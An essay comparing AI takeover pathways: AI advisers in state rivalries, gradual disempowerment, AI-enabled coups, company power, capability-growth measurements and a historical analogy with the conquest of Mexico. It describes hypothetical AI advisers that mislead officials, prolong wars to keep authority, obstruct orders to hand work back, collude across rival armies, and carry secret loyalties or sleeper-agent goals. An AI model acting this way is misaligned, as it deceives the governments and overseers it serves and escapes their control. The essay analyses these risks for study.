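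The model assumes that a second grant adds no danger, which leaves out a possibility that favours restraint. If each grant carried its own independent risk *q*, each state would get 2(1 − *q*)² when both granted, and with *q* above 1/2 a state would do better to refrain even if its rival had granted. If everyone accepted that the risk was very high, the race might stop without any trust between the states.

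### From indispensable to in charge

The example assumes that AI systems with authority may displace their users, but being indispensable isn't enough for them to do that. Alexander draws a comparison with medieval lords, who depended on their serfs' labour and probably didn't imagine that the serfs loved them. The lords expected the serfs to keep working as long as the lords kept their side of the bargain and could crush anyone who challenged them. A modern government also depends on the engineers who run its power grid, but those engineers don't govern the country.

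A dependent ruler might also have a choice of suppliers. If one company's AI system begins to overreach, the government can replace it with another company's, which gives a system that aims to keep its position a reason to behave. This seems a serious check in peacetime, but in a war the government may not be able to take a month to move its air defences to a new system. The official who orders the change will also be blamed if the new system fails, whereas an official who follows a trusted adviser into a mistake will share the blame with many others.

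A ruler who successfully replaces one AI system with another still depends on AI. In Alexander's colonial example, Native leaders could choose between European powers, and in the end "the whole country belonged to Europeans of one stripe or another". Choice helps a ruler if at least one of the systems is trustworthy, or if the untrustworthy ones work against each other. But Sotala notes that competition also gives each system a reason to act before another does. A ruler with several rival suppliers might therefore face a takeover attempt sooner, but it would be more likely to fail.

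The adviser may also stay faithful. Patel worried that people who relied on far more capable AI systems would be like an endangered species that depends on human goodwill. Shulman thought this depended on the systems' motives. A president has the final say over science policy without understanding most of the sciences, because advisers can explain the options honestly. AI systems that wanted to help could do the same for people, even on questions people could not work out themselves. In that case, rivalry would make both sides dependent on AI, but neither would lose power to it.

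Defenders of the rivalry view can reply that rivalry makes misalignment more likely. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race leaves less time for safety research and encourages developers to loosen restraints. They add that AI systems that don't put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. The point about lost time is more convincing than the point about influence, because a state at war would favour AI systems that won power for the state and would have strong reason to get rid of one that took power from it.

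A disloyal adviser would also have a hard job. Shulman pointed out that AI systems in training have to keep producing whatever their human evaluators rate most highly, including good plans for suppressing an AI revolt. No human conspiracy has had to work under such conditions. But this protects people only while they keep checking, and a government that fears defeat may check less.

Much then depends on what a ruler would lose by refusing the AI's advice. A government that keeps some troops, radios and generators that work without AI can still switch its AI systems off. If doing so would lose the war within a week, it probably won't, and the adviser can get its way without disobeying any orders. Peace would remove that risk, so a misaligned adviser would have a reason to keep the conflict going. Its advice against a settlement might be hard to tell from that of an honest adviser who thought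 the enemy's offer was a trick.

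## Loss of control without a plan, and seizure of power by people

A sudden takeover and a takeover through human rivalries both require AI systems that seek power. Gradual disempowerment doesn't, because people could lose their influence while every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. An AI-enabled coup doesn't either, because a person is the one seeking power. Solving misalignment therefore wouldn't rule out either of these last two. It could make a coup easier, because a plotter needs AI systems that obey.

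### Why states and markets have served people

People steer governments and companies on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies have also always needed people to run, and that this less visible dependence matters more. In one of its examples, farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because they want wages, and customers can pay for it because they earn wages too. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI replaced the workers, companies would no longer need people's labour, and people would no longer have wages to spend.

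States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, think this helps explain why states built schools and extended political rights.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government raises $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from people's wages and spending. If half the workforce went on strike for a year, the government would lose about $35 billion, or 35% of its revenue. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Revenue has grown to $300 billion, but only $15 billion comes from wages and the spending they support. The same strike would now cost the government 2.5% of its revenue. By then the government might also pay most citizens an income, so it could pressure them far more easily than they could pressure it.

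Kulveit and colleagues point to governments that already get most of their revenue from oil as states that depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Norway, though, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a change in where a government's revenue comes from. But Norway still relies on human police officers, judges and soldiers, and AI could replace them as well.

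The people who enforce a government's orders restrain it in two ways. If it treats the population they come from too badly, they may overthrow it, or stand aside while others do. Individuals can also refuse an order, such as one to fire on a crowd. An automated force that obeyed every order would remove both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a state break up a protest before it had properly begun.

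Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. The main change would be that citizens had less power to enforce election results. A government that ignores a result today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny, but a fully automated state would risk much less.

### How losses spread

People might hope to use their remaining influence in one area to protect themselves in another, for instance by voting for a tax on AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because economic power can also shape politics and culture. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from automation could do the same, and more automation would give them more money to do it.

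A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people come to depend heavily on the state instead of employers, just as the state stops depending on them. If the state then regulates AI-made media to protect public debate, it gains power over what voters hear. Giving voters more direct control of the state would limit that power but also expose the state to whatever ideas AI systems had made popular.

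Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them. This safeguard could fail if AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated ideas to each other, because a destructive ideology could then keep spreading without healthy human followers.

Competition makes it hard to keep people in control. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. A country that keeps its citizens influential might also fall behind, and the states whose populations have the least say could end up with the most powerful economies. Rivalry between states therefore speeds up gradual disempowerment, even if no AI system exploits it.

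People might live well for a long time while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before AI can do every task. In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people may be rich but no longer decide much. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Critch, whom they quote, estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction.

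The step from relative to absolute disempowerment seems the weakest. People would enter the transition with votes, armies and nearly all the property, and could use them to secure a permanent share of the wealth. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that property isn't enough, since England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The aristocrats lost influence but did not starve, so the comparison supports only relative disempowerment.

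Another objection is that AI systems that do what people ask could help people notice the problem and fix it. A voter could ask an honest AI adviser whether a bill would weaken voters. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But good advice doesn't give anyone bargaining power, so it would help most early on, while governments still needed their citizens.

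### Slow decline and sudden breakdown

The first part of Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) describes a gradual decline, and the second part is the crisis scenario covered earlier. In this gradual decline, which the paper calls a "slow-rolling catastrophe", AI makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, even if what they care about gets worse.

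This resembles gradual disempowerment, but here the fault lies in the targets people give the AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every system pursued the right target for its user. For example, two companies' AIs could each serve their shareholders faithfully while neither company needed workers.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk. In her accumulative scenario, smaller harms from manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights build up together until a shock causes a collapse. For example, a cyberattack on banks might disrupt a healthy country for a week, but cause a collapse in a country where few people trusted the news and many had just lost their jobs.

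The two gradual accounts are easy to confuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both under "gradual loss of control", which it treats as unintentional and involving many AI systems. But Kasirzadeh's account leads to a collapse that everyone would notice, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account people could lose their last real influence while the economy was growing and public services were running normally.

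### Whether people would accept it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both gradual accounts treat people as onlookers and include only feedback loops that make matters worse. Jedlička expects some loops to counter these, as people who lose their jobs or autonomy organise against AI. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

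Jedlička also expects adoption to be uneven. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers. China's Communist Party can restrict both AI and what people say about it, while the United States relies largely on voluntary measures. AI would therefore replace people faster in some countries than in others, and some countries might stop or reverse the process. This is a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, who describe the eventual disempowerment as global and permanent.

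The criticism is only partly fair. They ask whether people would notice and unite, and answer that economic pressure and automated police could prevent it. Jedlička acknowledges that they discuss revolt but thinks they dismiss it too quickly. The historical examples are inconclusive, because by Jedlička's account the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Automated forces might put down a modern revolt more easily, so a revolt would be hardest to suppress early on, before those forces existed.

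Open conflict over AI would seem to make a takeover through human rivalries more likely. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, facing a resistance movement of people harmed by AI. The loyalists would have their own reasons to protect AI systems, arm them and treat attempts to switch them off as attacks. A misaligned system would then have a faction ready to defend it. Jedlička adds in a footnote that a sufficiently advanced AI system might be able to trigger such upheavals itself.

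In the border war described earlier, both armies gave AI systems more authority, but in this conflict one side wants less AI. A resistance movement that distrusted AI would be less likely to give AI systems more authority, and if it won an election it might take authority away from them. The pathway becomes more convincing if the movement decides it can't beat AI-equipped opponents without AI of its own. Uneven adoption could also either help or hinder a takeover. A country that has fallen behind may accept dangerous help to catch up, but a country that still runs its army and power stations with people can help others resist.

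Jedlička's argument therefore gives good reasons to expect human conflict but weaker reasons to expect AI systems to end up in charge. Jedlička says little about whether the systems would want power, and leaves open whether a revolt would stop AI, strengthen those already in power or have no lasting effect.

### Coups that need few people

Even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to take part. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle.

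Singular loyalty means that AI systems obey a particular leader even against the law. Suppose tension with a rival power is rising and an army buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority if they conflict. A year later, the robots carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. The head of state may not have planned a coup when the army bought the robots.

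AI systems with a secret loyalty appear to serve the public while working for someone else. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation would pass the loyalty on to the systems it built, and the armed forces would eventually buy one of their successors, without any other human needing to know. Researchers have already built AI "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them, although doing this in a laboratory is much easier than building a secretly loyal robot army that passes every military inspection.

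Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable AI. They could have millions of copies develop weapons, hack computers or find loopholes in the constitution, with no human staff who might alert the press. They wouldn't need to defeat the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Exclusive access would also make the other two methods easier, since the same AI could advise a president on which systems to deploy or help an executive hide a secret loyalty from inspectors.

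Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that developers train AI systems to obey the law and check them for secret loyalties. A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards, but would have to do so while other people still had the power to object.

The plotters might also be wrong about whom their AI systems serve. Forethought expects that a coup using AI systems that only pretend to be loyal could succeed for a while, until the systems seized power for themselves. Such a coup could be one stage of an AI takeover, with the plotters as the faction that helped the systems gain power.

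### Presidents, companies and the odds

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The author, who writes on LessWrong under that name, assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%.

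These numbers come from one person's judgement. nonplus combined gut estimates of the totals with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. The model is useful for checking whether those judgements are consistent with each other, but not whether they are right. nonplus gives wide ranges around the results.

We also can't compare the 23% directly with estimates of AI takeover, because nonplus assumes there are no misaligned systems to cause one. Someone who accepts the 23% but thinks there is a 40% chance that both assumptions hold would put the chance of this outcome at about 9%, plus any risk from cases where they fail.

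nonplus gives company leaders a low share because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, is less confident that this check would last. Her argument starts from defence. Police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and governments will increasingly need AI to find software flaws, detect fraud and guard against drones. The best AI companies are currently within a few months of each other, so a government can choose between them. After an intelligence explosion, the leader could be so far ahead that no other AI system could protect a government against the leader's.

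Cotra describes two ways the company could use this position. It could sell its AI to the police and the army while keeping the AI loyal to the chief executive, so that the government would in effect be full of double agents. Or it could sell nothing and use its AI to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* similarly argues that if progress is fast enough after the first AGI (AI that can do roughly anything a person can) is built, the project that built it decides what happens next, including whether to share its power.

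Whether nonplus or Cotra is right depends largely on timing. A government can arrest an executive or cut off a data centre's electricity as long as its police don't rely on that executive's AI and it knows what the company has built. AI executives signed a commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), it left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the job of receiving reports. Under such an arrangement, officials could learn of a dangerous lead too late to use the powers that nonplus counts on.

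Cotra would require companies to sell any AI model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders checking both. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she also considers keeping several companies at a similar level of AI capability, but points out that a closer race leaves less time to make AI systems safe. This policy could therefore reduce the risk of a coup by one company while increasing the risk of a misaligned system.

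### Telling the accounts apart

Gradual disempowerment, an AI-enabled coup and a takeover through human rivalries can all begin when a general or a minister gives an AI system work that a person used to do. Measures of how much work people have handed over to AI therefore can't distinguish the three scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws, but all of these could rise in each scenario.

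Finding out whom the AI systems serve would help more. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025), a summary of the Forethought report, compares a coup with an AI takeover step by step and finds that they differ mainly in whether superhuman AI seizes power for a small group or for itself. In gradual disempowerment, each system may go on serving its own user. These differences should affect how AI systems respond when people try to take power back, and whom they help when nobody seems to be watching.

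| What people could observe | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coup | Takeover through human rivalries |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official orders AI systems to hand work back to people | The systems comply, but costs rise and managers soon reverse the order | The systems comply only if their leader agrees | The systems delay, mislead or find people who will block the order |
| Inspectors find that AI systems have lied | The lies have no common purpose | The lies help the same few people | The lies help AI systems keep or gain authority |
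| The enemy offers peace | Automation continues because it is cheaper | The leader keeps control of the forces after the war | The AI advisers find reasons to reject the offer |

Secret contact between the AI systems of two hostile armies would also suggest that the systems were misaligned. Cotra thinks that badly misaligned systems on the American and Chinese sides might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed. Systems that were truly loyal to rival leaders, or that simply did their jobs, would have no reason to do this.

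Other signs would be harder to interpret. Hadshar described one scenario to 80,000 Hours, which publishes research and interviews on global problems. In it, the United States still holds elections and people are content because they are getting richer, but a small group decides foreign policy and shapes what everyone believes. To most citizens this would look like gradual disempowerment. Investigators would have to trace decisions back to the group, and its members might sincerely believe they were only following good advice.

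A government could test its AI systems by ordering a military base to run without them for a month. If the systems obstructed the order in a way that served no human leader, that would be strong evidence of an AI takeover in progress. Cooperation would be much weaker evidence against one, because a misaligned system might cooperate if it expected to regain its authority after the month, and so might a system secretly loyal to a leader who wasn't ready to act.

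## How fast AI improves and how large a lead can grow

An AI system far ahead of every opponent could take over alone, but one only slightly ahead would need someone else's army. How far ahead a project can get depends on how fast AI improves and whether its rivals improve at the same pace.

### Measurements from late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives them a large set of mostly software tasks and rates each task by how long skilled people take to finish it. A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. By the time of the report, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable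 answers.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

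The choice of tasks is a more serious limit. Developers can train AI systems intensively on programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in those two fields. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, which takes judgement, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A takeover would require strategy and persuasion, which are at least as hard to score.

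METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the leading developer that makes the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Scores on Anthropic's internal index of AI ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check that guess properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

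OpenAI publishes more about its own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these results:

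| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These results are hard to reconcile with a horizon of 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of the gap may come from how Naam converted scores on a general index of AI ability into time horizons, but much of it is probably real, since METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. However, the size of a lead depends more on how fast AI improves than on its current level, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks in seven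 months.

### What a three-month lead is worth

The leading developers are close together. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gives both companies a model score of 174 and reports similar commitments to spend on computing, $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a little further back. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days they took to match scores that proprietary models had reached. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

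So three months is a realistic gap between a leader and a determined follower. The next table shows how far ahead three months puts the leader if both improve at the same rate.

| Time horizons double every | Leader's advantage after a three-month head start | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours | Head start needed for a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 15 hours | 12 months |
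| 1.8 months | 3.2 times | 8.5 hours | 6 months |
| 2 weeks | 90 times | 18 minutes | just under 7 weeks |

At the current pace, a three-month lead amounts to less than one doubling. Progress would have to be almost eight times faster than METR measured to match the last row.

A time horizon doesn't measure military strength. AI ability has no agreed unit either, as Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026). A system with a time horizon 1.8 times as long as its rival's might be no better at planning an air campaign, or it might find a software flaw that shuts down the enemy's radar. A 90-fold advantage would be more worrying, but nobody knows how many missiles it would take to offset it.

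The table also leaves out the case that matters most to the sudden-takeover view, in which only the leader speeds up. If the leader starts three months ahead and doubles every 1.8 months because its own AI systems do much of its research, while the follower still doubles every 3.6 months, then a year later the leader is about 18 times ahead. The follower would need another 15 months to reach the level the leader has at that point.

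There is little sign of this so far. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4, which might suggest that Anthropic is pulling away. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

A lead could still grow without showing up in public scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. If companies keep their strongest systems internal, comparing released models shows how close the leaders were some time ago.

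### Kokotajlo's argument from industrial history

Even slow progress might let one project get dangerously far ahead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo assumed for the sake of argument that AI would bring something like an industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, and asked how large a lead would have been decisive in the original Industrial Revolution.

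Kokotajlo estimated that a technological lead of about 30 years would put one side in a position to defeat the rest of the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If change comes 10 times faster, a lead of 3 years should be enough, and at 100 times faster, 0.3 years should be. He put the chance that one project or AI system would get into this position at 30% or more.

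Kokotajlo noted that England tried to keep its inventions at home during the Industrial Revolution, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. He expected AI companies to do better because they only have to guard one organisation for a few years, not an entire economy for decades. Even with spies inside the American atom bomb project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

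He overstates the equivalent of a six-month lead in industrial times as 15 to 150 years. At 10 to 100 times the speed, it would be 5 to 50 years, and the lower part of that range is well below his own 30-year standard.

Kokotajlo found a bigger mistake himself a few months later. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. Suppose a company has 100 useful ideas that nobody else has, and its competitors come up with 100 ideas a year, so the company is a year ahead. If everyone then starts working ten times faster, the same 100 ideas give it a lead of about five weeks, and it would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

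He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public ideas are like a wind that pushes both cars, and if most of the acceleration comes from that wind, the gap in seconds shrinks.

This changes how to read the table above, which keeps the head start at three months in every row. If progress doubles in speed because of ideas that everyone shares, the head start shrinks to about six weeks and the leader stays 1.8 times ahead. The advantage grows to 3.2 times only if the follower remains three months behind. The size of the lead therefore depends on whether the extra speed comes from a company's private AI systems or from research and tools that its competitors can also use. METR's study is partial evidence for private systems, since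 it attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Anthropic also described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", as a company would if it thought it had ideas worth keeping secret.

Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a slow takeoff, and that leads of this size are fairly common in technology. But he gave up the claim that a project could easily keep such a lead while everything around it sped up. When a commenter suggested that the essay's core claim survived, he agreed that a decisive lead was still possible, but said the corrected argument came close to the opposite conclusion, since such a lead becomes less likely when progress is spread more widely.

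Kokotajlo also thought that one company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano, whose forecast he had borrowed, accepted that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, already controlled by its own AI systems, taking over the US government through lobbying and activism rather than war.

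That answer moves him towards the rivalry view, because the AI systems end up using a state that already has an army. His reply to the objection that rivals might form a coalition against the leader moves him similarly. He said that a successful coalition could count as another project with a decisive advantage, but an AI system leading a broad coalition has many human allies.

### What limits the feedback loop

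In the sudden-takeover view, AI systems that do AI research will break this pattern of shrinking leads. For that to happen, the feedback loop of AI improving AI has to overcome at least two obstacles. Ideas get harder to find, and researchers need computers to test them.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's estimate to work out how much AI must already be helping researchers. AI ability grows through better methods and more computing power for training. If better methods alone doubled the overall pace, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten times,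 because a company that moves faster uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff put their own gain at around twelve times.

By the same calculation, these obstacles limit the effect of a tenfold increase in research labour to a doubling of overall progress. Cotra still thinks the increase could compound very quickly, and a simple extrapolation of the trend would reach superintelligence within a year.

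Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. Some economists had argued that extra labour would achieve little unless computing power also grew faster. Progress at Anthropic still doubled when its labour grew faster but its computing power didn't, so Davidson thinks the strongest form of their argument is wrong. A shortage of computing power could still slow research later. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before METR's report but says it "still could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects progress to be two to three times faster once AI systems do all AI research.

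Ord (2026) sets out the mathematics behind this disagreement in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A common model holds computing power fixed and tracks how efficiently AI systems use it. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. This speeds up research but doesn't double its pace, because some of the researchers duplicate each other's work. The next improvement is also harder to find.

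Suppose, using invented percentages, that the extra researchers raise the pace by 52% and the harder problems cut it by 19%. The pace then rises by about 23% with each doubling, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first took four months, the model would predict infinite efficiency within about 21 months. If the harder problems instead cut the pace by 46%, each doubling would take longer than the last and the explosion would die out. As far as Ord knows, nobody in the field expects infinite efficiency. Some factor missing from the model must therefore become dominant before efficiency reaches that point.

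Ord argues that the missing factor is often generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. The standard equations treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test each new system. If every generation takes three months, and efficiency doubles in the first, quadruples in the second, then grows 8-fold and 16-fold, it rises about a thousandfold in a year. But as long as generations stay the same length, the curve never becomes vertical, however fast the gains grow. If each generation instead took half as long as the last, starting from three months, infinitely many would fit into six months. Real generations can't keep shrinking like this, and Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end once developers can't shorten them any further.

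His result does not rule out a thousandfold gain in a year, which could upset any balance of power even without a vertical curve. Long generations are also dangerous because, if each new system is a huge step up from the last, people get little chance to learn from systems of intermediate ability, and a rival one generation behind has a far less capable system.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the explosion would start. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists him among sceptics who think the case for it often depends on poorly supported premises, either about rapidly accelerating growth or about what greater intelligence would achieve in practice. METR's findings weaken the first objection. Progress at one company seems to have sped up, mainly because of AI. But one doubling of the pace in a year doesn't show that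 the next doubling will come sooner. The figures published by METR and OpenAI don't address the second objection, because they all describe work on computers.

Factories are an even slower limit, because a new chip plant takes years to build and better software can't cut that to weeks. The models that Ord and Davidson discuss leave factories out by holding computing power fixed, so they describe an explosion in software alone. If software progress stalled early, the lead would go to whoever had the most chips and electricity, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to spend similar amounts on those.

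### How pace affects each route

At today's pace and with today's gaps, an AI system would probably need allies to take over. A system 1.8 times ahead on software tasks has no obvious way to defeat several states whose own AI systems are a few months behind. It could do much more by advising a state that already had an army. Rival states would also stay nearly equal, which is when the rivalry argument is strongest. Gradual disempowerment also fits this pace, since companies and governments need years to replace their workers.

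For a sudden takeover, progress has to be fast, but the leader also has to keep most of its gains private, and the loop of AI improving AI has to run for many rounds before experiments or chips hold it back. If all this happened, doublings every two weeks would turn a three-month lead into a 90-fold lead, and the follower's AI systems could offer little protection.

The leader's factories and armies would not grow 90-fold in the meantime, so even this system might start by recruiting a human faction. The whole contest might last only a few months.

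Very fast progress could also make human factions more dangerous to each other. A state that is three months behind might learn that its rival's AI systems have begun to double in ability every two weeks. It could live with the current gap, but within months it might have no say in anything. Its best chance would be to act at once, by stealing the rival's latest model, attacking its data centres, or putting its own half-tested AI in charge of its missiles. The leading state could foresee this and would have reason to let AI run its air defences, because an attack could come before officials had time to meet. Ord warns that a stronger feedback loop makes a winner-take-all contest more likely. States that expect such a contest will take risks they would refuse in a slower one.

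They might take those risks over a lead that doesn't exist. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research in mid-July. METR had the company's cooperation and private data, but its judgment still appeared almost four months later. A foreign intelligence service would have less information and would be trying to measure a lead of roughly three months.

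## Conquests won with local allies

A side with a modest lead can win a great deal if it finds allies. The usual evidence comes from the sixteenth century, when a few hundred Spaniards brought down the two largest empires in the Americas. In an interview with the military historian Si Sheppard, Patel (2026) says that native people made up 99% of the conquerors' forces. He argues that an AI takeover would not be the first time outsiders with unfamiliar motives used better technology and diplomacy to take over a much larger society. Historians tell these stories differently from most writers on AI, and some of the differences matter for the comparison.

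### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, by Kokotajlo's count. He eventually fought an alliance of three cities, usually called the Aztec Empire, that dominated several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had more than 200,000 inhabitants.

Cortés's most important ally was Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the empire for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo describes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) how the Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards in September 1519 and then joined them. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, local knowledge and a refuge. They had reason to expect acceptable terms in return, because a victorious city in central Mexico usually demanded taxes but left the losers' politics and religion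 alone. Spain was starting to build an empire that controlled both directly, which the Tlaxcalans had never experienced.

The Spaniards entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519 and fled by night in late June 1520, with heavy losses. The Mexica, the people of the capital, then tried to rally the other native states to destroy them. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) describes how the Tlaxcalan ruler Maxixcatzin persuaded his people to stay loyal to Cortés. The defeated Spaniards by then relied on Tlaxcalan hospitality, so Tlaxcala could probably have ended the invasion that summer.

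Other allies came from inside the empire. Tetzcoco was one of its three ruling cities. According to the 2015 edition of Alva Ixtlilxochitl's *The Native Conquistador*, a chronicle by a descendant of Tetzcoco's kings, the city's royal family split. The ruler fled to Tenochtitlan, while several of his brothers and half-brothers sided with Cortés, who put one of them on the throne. The new ruler then urged his relatives and vassals to join the attack.

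According to Kokotajlo, when the final siege began in May 1521, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spaniards made up about 1% of their side, and the two sides may have been roughly equal in size. The city fell in August, 28 months after Cortés landed.

Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. The allies lost their independence gradually and to different degrees. Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century, and its people joined Spanish campaigns from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. Huexotzinco, another ally, wrote to the king in 1560 to ask for lower taxes and complained that Tlaxcala had received better rewards.

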